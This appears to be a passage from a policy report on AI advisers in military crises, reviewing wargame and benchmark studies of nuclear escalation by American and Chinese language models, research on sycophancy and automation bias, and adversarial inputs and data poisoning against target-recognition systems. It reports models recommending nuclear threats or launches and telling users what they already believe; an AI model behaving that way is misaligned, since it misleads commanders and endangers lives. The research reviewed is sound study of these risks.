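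Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the rival back down. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives 18% in his main text and 14% (four cases in 28) in an appendix. Opponents that backed down acted less aggressively but conceded nothing. The ladder offered eight concessions, starting with a symbolic gesture of restraint, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their positions before the crisis, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of choices.

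The rules probably explain much of this. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game outright. A side that made a concession therefore usually lost territory at once, and benefited only if its rival later responded in kind. Accidents could make an action more aggressive but never less. In one scenario, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation.

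Deadlines mattered too, at least for GPT-5.2. It reached 450 in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, since each scenario either always had a deadline or never did.

### American and Chinese models

Chinese models appear mainly in tests that ask for a single decision. Researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, have published two large sets of such questions. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, then varied the countries to make more than 66,000 questions. Of the seven models they tested, China's Qwen2 72B and two American models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, were significantly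 more escalatory than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

The more recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), covers four models from each country. It contains 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises between states. In each crisis, the model advises a real nuclear-armed country and chooses between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The researchers put every question to every model five times, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers across the whole benchmark.

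Of the models tested, China's GLM-4.7 chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use most often, in 23% of its answers about crises, and China's ERNIE 4.5 did so least often, in 8%. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers.

Many of the models also gave inconsistent advice, as the table shows for the crisis questions.

| Model | Developer's country | All five answers identical | Some answers nuclear, others not |
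|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 36% | 20% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 49% | 17% |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 37% | 27% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 25% | 42% |

The Chinese models were less consistent on average, but ERNIE was about as consistent as Claude and GPT-5.2, and four models are too few to represent a country. Jensen and colleagues don't attribute any of the differences to where the developers are based. Consistency also doesn't imply caution, since Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended nuclear use most often.

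The country receiving the advice made a larger difference. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. In the 2025 test, by contrast, models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The two tests used different models and questions, so they don't contradict each other, but they give no reason to expect AI advisers to favour one country consistently. Some of the variation may be appropriate because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan openly threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which was mentioned in a quarter of the written answers the researchers examined for China.

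American and Chinese models behaved more alike when the scenario strongly favored attacking. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), the model advises a nuclear-armed country against a rival without nuclear weapons. The prompt says the leadership expects to win, a launch will eliminate the rival immediately and retaliation is impossible. It doesn't mention civilians or ethics. Depending on the language and which side was winning, DeepSeek V3.2 launched in 83% to 100% of runs, Qwen3-Max in 87% to 100% and GPT-5.2 in 93% to 100%. The three Claude models were usually more restrained, but they differed widely. When the prompt was in English and the country they advised was already far ahead, Opus 4.6 never launched, Haiku 4.5 launched in 7% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 40%. When the contest was even, Opus still never launched, but Haiku launched in 33% of runs and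 Sonnet in 93%.

Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the model versions they tested, and developers have since released newer ones. The nuclear benchmark used only English, and Touchent used English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, so neither shows how models would respond to a Chinese officer's prompt in Chinese.

### Where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the AI players in their wargame to use nuclear weapons, but in the first two setups they didn't. Both researchers work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In their game, two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, have a long-running border dispute. The models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. In the first setup, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided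 war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries again avoided war. The models launched nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may cause the escalation, rather than anything in the model. They admit they can't be sure, because they ran each setup only a few times and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way. If a setup ended peacefully in all of five runs, for example, the true rate of nuclear use could still be as high as 45%.

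A competing explanation is that models learn to escalate from their training text. Rivera and colleagues raised this possibility in 2024, noting that scholars of international relations write more about how countries escalate than about how they calm a crisis. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie have since made a similar argument.

Touchent's experiment offers some indirect support. With an English prompt and a side that was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on victims. But most of the models that launched readily in English also did so in Japanese, and nobody outside the developers can check what any of these models were trained on. The instruction to do all its analysis in English also more than doubled Claude Sonnet's launch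 rate, which was 40% in English runs without it.

That result fits a third explanation, the wording of the prompt. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated Rivera's game without an opening crisis, using a small model, Mistral-7B. They asked it to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before choosing its actions. This request added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, and the average escalation score fell by 57%. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, cut the score by 48%. Tension still rose over the 14 days, though to a lower level. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the average by only 8%, so asking for the model's thoughts seems to have had more effect than giving it information.

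Wording had weaker effects in the nuclear benchmark. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned the option of a nuclear strike increased the rate of nuclear choices by at most eight percentage points. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. One small model in one game is weak evidence for that conclusion, and an adversary or a careless officer could presumably write a prompt that makes the model escalate more.

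The menu could also cause escalation if it leaves out what a model would otherwise recommend. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their nuclear questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about crises and in 28 of 72 answers on other nuclear subjects. For 28 of these 40 answers, at least one of two expert reviewers thought the model's alternative was closest to the option it usually chose. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative than the usual choice and four were more forceful. The menu therefore seems to have only a modest effect on single questions. It may matter more in a long game, where a model might otherwise propose a meeting or ask for more information first.

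A researcher's scoring can make one model look more dangerous than another without changing what either model does, as in Rivera's game. If the game itself rewards escalation, as Payne's does with territory, the reward may also change the models' choices. If so, Payne's results partly measure how well the models understood the rules.

Finally, each model may have a stable disposition. In the nuclear benchmark, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly in their choices about crises, even though the questions were identical. Payne thinks that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that a deadline could overcome this reluctance. But how far GPT-5.2 escalated varied enormously between experiments. It launched almost every time in Touchent's game, but recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers about crises in the benchmark. Playing against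 a copy of itself in Payne's tournament, it went 40 turns without passing the lowest step of nuclear signalling. How far models escalate appears to depend mostly on the setting, with disposition explaining why some go further than others in the same setting.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

League and Dawson propose an experiment with one scenario and one fixed version of one model. The experiment would vary whether the game assigns a goal and whether the model picks its moves from a menu or writes its own. They think a few hundred runs would be enough.

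Another variation worth adding is whether escalation earns territory. That would make eight combinations, or 400 runs at 50 runs each. Each factor could then be judged by comparing the 200 runs at one setting with the 200 at the other, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. People who don't know which setup produced a move should classify it, since free text has no ready-made score. Comparing the remaining explanations would take further runs.

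| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Assign a goal, or let the model set its own | Escalation rises mainly when the game assigns a goal |
| The menu | Offer fixed options, or allow free text | Escalation falls when the model writes its own moves |
| Rewards in the game | Give territory for escalation, or don't | Escalation falls when it no longer earns territory |
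| The researcher's score | Score the same moves in several ways | The ranking of models depends on the score |
| The prompt | Reword or translate it without changing the facts | Escalation changes with the wording |
| Training text | Train two copies of an open model further, one on peacefully settled crises and one on unrelated text | Only the copy that read about settled crises becomes more restrained |
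| A stable disposition | Repeat everything with other models | The same models escalate most in every setup |

The causes may well interact. For example, a goal might affect escalation only when the menu of actions makes force the obvious way to achieve it. Detecting that interaction would take more runs than detecting either effect alone.

*The Prompt War* (2025) argues for using simpler tests as well, because games between models over many turns are too complicated to isolate the causes of a decision. Its experiment varied seven facts in a short description of a possible military intervention and ran each version 100 times. Researchers could use such tests to find which facts affect the decision, then check whether the effects also appear in a full game. Two governments could use the same design to test for a shared cause of escalation without asking what either military's software recommends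 in a real plan.

### Whether these games say anything about advice

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that abstract games in which two language models fight a nuclear crisis by themselves offer little insight into real escalation. No government proposes to use models this way. He gives his models military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human exercises, and runs specific scenarios hundreds of times, including a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. In these runs, a side tends to use nuclear weapons when it is about to lose the conventional war in the region, and their use usually stays limited. Human exercises led him to a similar view of when leaders would consider using them.

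Keay's results are a good reason not to read Payne's 95% as a forecast. They are less reassuring about the advice models might give. The United States and China both want to avoid limited nuclear war, so a model that readily recommends it could be dangerous even if it never recommends destroying cities. The corpus Keay supplies may also steer the models towards conclusions that strategists have already reached.

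A stronger version of the objection is that a human adviser or leader would reject bad advice. Several of the experiments do measure advice. Players in the Taiwan Strait game make recommendations to a president, and models in the nuclear benchmark recommend which option a country should take. According to the benchmark's paper, military planners also give decision-makers a short list of options to compare, and a leader can't choose an option the software left off.

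But none of these experiments measures what a leader does after reading the advice. People may correct a model's errors, or they may rely on it too much. Inconsistent answers like those in the benchmark could even help by giving an officer a reason to doubt the advice, but only if he asks the same question twice. For a government choosing an AI adviser, the single-question tests are therefore more relevant than the tournaments. The most useful next step would be to give the advice to experienced officers and compare their decisions with those of officers who receive none.

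### Two advisers facing each other

The evidence doesn't show that American and Chinese models err in opposite directions. GLM and ERNIE, both Chinese, differ from each other more than the two countries' models consistently differ. In the benchmark, models from both countries almost never recommended nuclear use but recommended nuclear threats far more often. It is hard to say whether those threats were errors, because no experts answered the same questions and some threats may have been appropriate for the country concerned.

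If rival advisers do share a tendency, the danger depends on whether the same crises trigger it in both. Suppose one side consults GLM and the other ERNIE, and the two models choose nuclear options independently at their average rates of 23% and 8%. At least one will do so in about 29% of crises, and both will in about 2%. If ERNIE instead chooses nuclear options only in crises where GLM does too, at least one will do so in 23% of crises, and both will in 8%. Similar advisers would then produce fewer crises with any nuclear threat, but more in which both sides make one.

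This calculation leaves out how each side reacts to the other, which Payne's games suggest matters a great deal. In his scenario about a test of alliance leadership, two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling. GPT-5.2 against Claude reached step 575, an attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland, and Claude against Gemini reached threats to destroy cities. Two advisers can therefore do much worse than one, but they don't always. None of the experiments compares crises where both leaders have AI advisers with crises where only one does, so the size of the added danger is unknown.

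Under the test for shared harm, a rival's adviser that is too quick to recommend nuclear threats is worth fixing, because it raises the chance of an unwanted war and the other side gains little from it in an ordinary conflict. A rival would probably prefer to leave an overly restrained adviser as it is. GPT-5.2 was too restrained in its four games without deadlines against other models, and it lost all of them as its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. A government might also hesitate to make its own adviser more cautious unless its rival did the same, although Payne's rules exaggerate the disadvantage of restraint by giving territory to whichever side escalates more.

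Inconsistent advice is probably the easiest of these faults to cooperate on. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 42% of the benchmark's crisis questions, and the PLA has sought equipment for working with DeepSeek models. American planners can't reliably exploit this inconsistency because they can't know which answer a Chinese officer will receive. In a nuclear crisis, they would have good reason to want the model to answer consistently.

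## Evidence on AI that agrees with its user and people who trust it too much

The wargame experiments measured what a model recommends, but most left out the opinion of the person asking, and a commander usually has one. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 60% chance that an enemy is preparing an attack. He asks an adviser whether it is, and the adviser is right 80% of the time and doesn't know what the commander thinks. In 100 such situations, the enemy is preparing an attack in 60, and the adviser says yes in 48 of them. In the other 40, the adviser wrongly says yes in eight. A yes is therefore correct in 48 cases out of 56, so the commander should raise his estimate to about 86%.

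Now suppose the adviser knows the commander's view. Half the time he agrees with it regardless of the evidence, and otherwise he judges the evidence as before. When an attack is coming, he says yes 30 times to agree with the commander and 24 times because of the evidence. When none is coming, he says yes 20 times to agree and four times because of the evidence. An attack is now coming in 54 of the 78 cases where he says yes, or about 69%. But a commander who thinks the adviser is independent will still put the chance at 86%.

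| In 100 situations | Independent adviser | Adviser who agrees half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes, attack coming | 48 | 54 |
| Says yes, no attack coming | 8 | 24 |
| Says no, attack coming | 12 | 6 |
| Says no, no attack coming | 32 | 16 |
| Chance of attack after a yes | 86% | 69% |
| Chance of attack after a no | 27% | 27% |

If the commander puts his forces on alert after every yes, he will have three times as many false alarms with the agreeable adviser as with the other one, but miss half as many attacks. A no is equally informative from either adviser, because even the agreeable one contradicts the commander only on the basis of the evidence, though he does so half as often.

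The harm therefore depends on how often the software merely agrees, and on how far its users allow for this.

### Why training on approval produces agreement

PLA Daily blamed sycophancy on training with human feedback, and research supports this. In this training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They use these choices to build a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

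Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this process makes a model more sycophantic. In the simplest case, every answer that endorses the user's mistake earns one score and every answer that corrects it earns another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by

e^(β × Δ)

Here Δ is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting, and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If Δ is 1 and the model agreed with a mistake 20% of the time before training, the rate rises to about 40% when β is 1 and to 65% when β is 2. If the model had agreed only 0.1% of the time, the rate would stay below 1% in both cases. Training on approval therefore has the most effect on questions where the model's answers already vary.

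If Δ is negative, the same training makes the model less sycophantic. To measure how often Δ is positive, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Δ was positive for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, meaning the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

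People may prefer an agreeable answer because it seems supportive or because they hold the same mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. They haven't tested this, but a military that tuned a model on feedback from its own officers would probably have them rate answers to their own questions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April update to ChatGPT that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had held sycophancy in check. The new version validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a trial had liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release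 test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout. A military that chose an assistant by how much its officers liked it could easily make the same mistake.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually measure sycophancy by asking a model the same question with and without the user's view, or by having the user push back after the model answers.

*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the first method, in Chinese, on three Chinese models. The researchers asked 12,165 factual questions from real web searches in three ways: neutrally, with the user saying he thought the answer was yes, and with the user saying he thought it was no. The model had to reply yes, no or uncertain. The gap between a model's accuracy when the user is right and when he is wrong is a simple measure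 of how far it follows him. The table also shows this gap after the researchers told the model not to accommodate the user's view unless it was true. "Reasoning" means the model works through the problem at length before it answers.

| Model | Reasoning | Correct when the user is right | Correct when the user is wrong | Gap (points) | Gap after the instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
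| Qwen-Plus | Off | 57.0% | 51.7% | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-Plus | On | 71.0% | 56.1% | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Off | 48.1% | 47.4% | 0.7 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | On | 63.9% | 54.8% | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | Off | 52.7% | 42.1% | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | On | 73.1% | 63.0% | 10.1 | 11.0 |

DeepSeek without reasoning hardly followed the user, but its answers were unstable. When the user stated a wrong belief, 12% of its previously correct answers became wrong and 18% became uncertain. Most of these changes probably had little to do with agreement, since the model was wrong about as often when the user was right. Tests of sycophancy therefore need to include users who are right as well, because counting only the answers that change after a user states a wrong view will exaggerate it.

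The instruction worked well for Qwen but had a drawback for Doubao. Without reasoning, Doubao's wrong answers to mistaken users fell from 22% to 12%, but its correct answers also fell, from 42% to 38%, because it chose "uncertain" half the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can avoid agreeing with a false belief without giving the right answer.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested how four American and four Chinese models responded to pushback in English, with reasoning switched off. After the model's first answer, the user pushed a particular alternative three times. The models ended up endorsing a wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts, but in 29.7% of those about logic puzzles where refuting the user's answer meant combining at least four clues. On personal choices, which have no correct answer, they endorsed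 what the user wanted in 77% of conversations.

The models adopted the user's wrong answer mostly on puzzles they couldn't solve themselves. They did so in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they usually failed and in 3.5% of those about puzzles they usually solved. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted the wrong answer 5% of the time when disproving it took four clues and 63% when it took eight. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all the puzzles and never adopted the user's wrong answer.

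This seems to contradict the Chinese results, where reasoning made Qwen and DeepSeek follow the user more. The kind of question probably explains the difference. Longer reasoning can help with a puzzle, which contains everything needed to solve it, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Judging whether an enemy is preparing an attack usually depends on missing facts, so reasoning may not protect the commander much.

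The models also differed widely. When asked for an exact figure that nobody has measured, Qwen3.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never endorsed the number the user pushed, but Gemini 3 Flash did in 36% of conversations. On disputed questions of policy, Grok 4.3 took the user's side in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 51%. A military therefore has to test the model it intends to use, on the kinds of questions its officers will ask, rather than rely on a general figure for sycophancy.

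### Whether users allow for it

An adviser's habit of agreeing does less harm if the commander knows about it. The Princeton experiment that Defense One described in March 2026 suggests that people don't adjust for it enough. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) starts with someone who reasons perfectly but assumes that a chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the world, when the chatbot actually draws them from what his own hypothesis predicts.

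Each example seems to confirm what he believes, although the chatbot would have found examples for a different belief just as readily. Suppose 60 commanders out of 100 expect an attack and 40 don't. After consulting this chatbot, the group will still split 60 to 40 on average, but most will be much surer of their view.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic psychology task. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence. A chatbot then gave them two more sequences, and they guessed and rated again after each one. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but the first sequence can easily suggest a narrower rule, such as numbers that rise by two.

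When the chatbot gave random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule, and average confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale. With ordinary GPT-5.1, only 5.9% found it, and confidence rose by five points. A chatbot instructed to confirm the user's guess had similar results: 8.4% found the rule, and confidence rose by 9.5 points.

The experiment is better evidence about selective examples than about flattery. A chatbot told to praise the user's thinking, but not told which examples to choose, had a success rate of 11.8%, twice that of ordinary GPT. The misleading examples were true, in that they fitted the real rule. A military assistant could do similar harm by retrieving only those genuine reports that support the commander's theory, and a test that checked each statement for accuracy would miss the problem. However, the task was abstract and took about five minutes,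 so people may be more careful when lives depend on the answer.

A larger experiment, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), points the other way. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, on subjects such as investing, forecasting the stock market and sharing money. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. An even more sycophantic version weakened the effect but still didn't drive people further apart than having no chatbot.

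Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, like a commander who moves only to 69%. They support this with the finding that the chatbot brought people who used AI at least weekly closer together than it did less frequent users. They also compared the chatbot with 102 other models and found that its sycophancy was about average, with no upward trend over time.

Their results suggest that general alarm about sycophancy is overdone. But users can discount a model's answers correctly only if they know roughly how sycophantic it is, and an officer may not know that the supplier changed the model last week. The chatbot also had useful information about investing and probability, which may have outweighed its bias, but it would usually have much less about a rival government's secret plans.

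### Kwik's remedies

In *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute examines sycophancy, the tendency of AI to agree with its user, as a technical, operational and organisational problem in military planning and targeting. The technical cause is how developers train the models. In operations, sycophancy worsens a commander's existing biases. The Asser Institute gives the example of an assistant that tells an officer a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. Over time, Kwik expects the whole organisation to trust the software too much, presumably because a system that rarely contradicts anyone seems reliable.

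As technical remedies, he proposes training models on conversations that challenge mistaken assumptions, and penalising answers that agree with the user but are wrong. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop RLHF from increasing sycophancy. To apply it, developers need software that reliably recognises agreement with a false view. Such software is feasible for trivia but difficult for intelligence analysis, where people may not find out which view is false until much later.

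Kwik argues that design can never remove the problem entirely, so militaries should also train users, for instance to avoid language that encourages agreement. The pushback tests suggest that whether the officer reveals his view at all matters most. Yang and colleagues found that fallacious arguments and emotional appeals moved the models no more than plain repetition, and that 84% of lasting concessions came after the first push. An officer should therefore ask his question before giving his opinion, but he can't fully hide that opinion if the software already has access to his plans and earlier messages.

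Finally, Kwik proposes procedures to limit the damage when sycophancy occurs anyway. For example, a second officer who doesn't know the commander's view could ask the question again in a fresh session. In the worked example, a yes obtained this way would again justify 86%.

### Trusting a machine that isn't trying to please

Automation bias can occur without sycophancy. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from what the researchers described as an AI algorithm or from a human analyst, and the researchers randomised whether it was right.

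People in the study changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The 16% figure is probably less certain, because only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer also wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was often right.

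In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers after 14% of recommendations and the civilians after 23%. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch if the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested, which made almost no difference to the civilians.

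Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and they cautiously suggest that military education helped. Skill at the task may be a simpler explanation. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians only 52%. The civilians did barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets' attention to testing is more promising, because it suggests that officers might use information about how well a system has performed.

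Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show the danger of relying on automation in combat. American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, less than two weeks later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and that crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. Horowitz and Kahn describe both accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures in which an automated aid made an error, the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft failed, and established practice favoured the automatic settings.

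People can also trust software too little. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgement instead. Teaching officers to distrust software in general could therefore cause accidents as well as prevent them.

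More recent cases are harder to interpret. Jeong and Yeo, in *Preventing Blind Trust*, cite reports that Israeli operators in Gaza spent as little as 20 seconds checking each target from a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such brief checks were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders had decided to accept. If so, any errors came more from policy than from automation bias, and training operators to be more sceptical would have prevented few of them.

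### Very little evidence from serving commanders

None of these experiments observed serving commanders using language models for military decisions, and the evidence about them is mostly anecdotal. Small Wars Journal's *AI is Not a Replacement for Your Staff. Or Your Therapist* quotes Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea: "Chat and I are really close lately". He talked about using AI to predict supply shortages and a chatbot for personal decisions, and he encouraged his subordinates to do the same. Yang and colleagues found the most agreement on personal choices, although nothing suggests that the chatbot misled Taylor.

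The Pentagon could collect much better evidence, since more than a million people use its AI platform. But Defense One found little sign that the Pentagon was monitoring how the tools affected their users, and a former senior military official suggested that the rush to deploy them was to blame. An official at Anthropic, whose models American planners were using, told Defense One that the company hadn't validated the models for compiling target lists.

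Researchers could turn the worked example into an experiment by giving officers the same 60% case and an adviser that agrees half the time, and telling only some of them that it does this. If only the officers who weren't told moved to 86%, publishing a model's sycophancy rate inside the headquarters might be an easy and effective safeguard.

### Whether better tests would help a rival fight

A military with a sycophantic AI adviser is more likely to start a war by mistake, which endangers its rival, but it also tends to fight worse, which helps its rival. A better test for sycophancy would reduce both effects. In the worked example, an independent adviser reduces false alarms from 24 to 8 and raises correct judgements from 70 to 80 in every 100.

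But withholding ordinary tests would do little to deny a rival this benefit. Researchers have already published methods, including the Chinese prompts that Liu and colleagues used on three of China's leading models, and PLA Daily has warned the Chinese military about the problem. Tests based on real war plans would be more valuable to a rival, but the two sides can measure whether a model defers to its user without sharing them.

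The effect also depends on how a developer responds to a poor result. Doubao became less likely to endorse a false belief mainly by answering "uncertain" more often. This would help a leader who was asking whether an enemy was about to strike, because an uncertain answer would give him a reason to check before acting. It would be much less useful to a commander who had ten minutes to choose a route for his tanks. A test that penalises false agreement but not honest uncertainty would therefore do more to restrain a rival than to help it fight. The rival would gain a larger military benefit from a test that rewarded only correct answers.

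The case for cooperating on sycophancy tests is fairly good. The tests would help a rival's military, but a competent rival could get most of that benefit alone. A leader might mistake an AI's repetition of his own fear for independent confirmation of an attack, and that danger is serious enough to justify helping the rival, especially where nuclear weapons are involved.

Better models could make automation bias worse, though. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Officers may stop checking an AI adviser that no longer flatters them, even when it is wrong. Jeong and Yeo propose that the United States and China each improve their own training on over-reliance, then discuss the cases and lessons from that training in unofficial talks. The two countries could start with accidents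 that are already public, such as the Patriot shootdowns, so that neither has to describe software now in use.

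## Tests and incidents involving false or spoofed sensor data

Even an AI adviser that never flatters anyone will mislead a commander if it receives false data. Data can be wrong in at least four ways, and a rival has more interest in preventing some of them than others.

Sensors can produce false data without being spoofed. On 3 October 1979, an American radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit and reported a launch. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) lists this among the alarms serious enough to bring in senior commanders. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the White House aide who took the call wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought he had left.

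Armies regard a rival's deliberate deception, which includes decoys, camouflage and spoofed signals, as a normal part of war. A third party, such as a militant group or another state, may use the same techniques and may want the two rivals to fight. Training data can also be corrupted before a system is in use, so that the model learns from false or wrongly labelled examples and then misreads sensors that are working properly. Engineers call this data poisoning when it is deliberate.

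All four can put the same false missile on the same screen.

### Why a classifier can be confident and wrong

A classifier turns an image or signal into a score, and the score into a level of confidence. In the simplest kind, which chooses between "missile" and "not a missile", the confidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is the score. A score of 2 gives 88% and a score of 6 gives 99.8%. The score rises with the features that distinguished missiles from other things in the training examples. It doesn't measure whether the new input resembles any of those examples. A fire of a type the classifier has never seen might have those features more strongly than an ordinary missile does, and so receive a higher score. The classifier also has no way to answer "neither of these, and I have never seen anything like it" unless its designers add one.

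Because an image contains many thousands of pixels, changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a large change in the score if they all push it in the same direction. Researchers call inputs deliberately altered in this way adversarial examples.

A classifier may also have learned the wrong features. If every training image of a certain tank came from one test range, for example, a model might learn to recognise the range. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) examined models that identify targets in synthetic aperture radar images, which satellites and aircraft can make at night and through cloud. The models relied more on the background than on the target, which made them look robust because altering the target affected their results less.

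A system can have all of these problems and still score high on accuracy. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) therefore lists accuracy, the ability to cope with new conditions, and resistance to interference as separate requirements.

### Results from the laboratory

Attacks that fool an AI system in simulation may work differently in the physical world. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested patterns designed to fool a program that finds vehicles in aerial images. In simulation, the most effective arrangement cut the program's confidence by an average of 85.5%. With printed patterns and a real vehicle, a different arrangement worked best, cutting confidence by about 66% to 80%. A military that tested only in simulation would therefore have misidentified the most effective arrangement.

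These figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. The program was older, and the researchers knew everything about how it worked, which an enemy rarely would. Their outdoor trial was still a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show how often such patterns would succeed in a war.

Defence agencies have funded research on making AI resistant to attack and published some of it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called GARD on defending AI against deceptive inputs, and in 2021 its researchers released a testbed and software tools that anyone could use. IARPA, the equivalent agency for the intelligence services, funded TrojAI, a programme to detect hidden faults deliberately planted in finished models. Rivals can therefore already obtain many of the general methods without any agreement.

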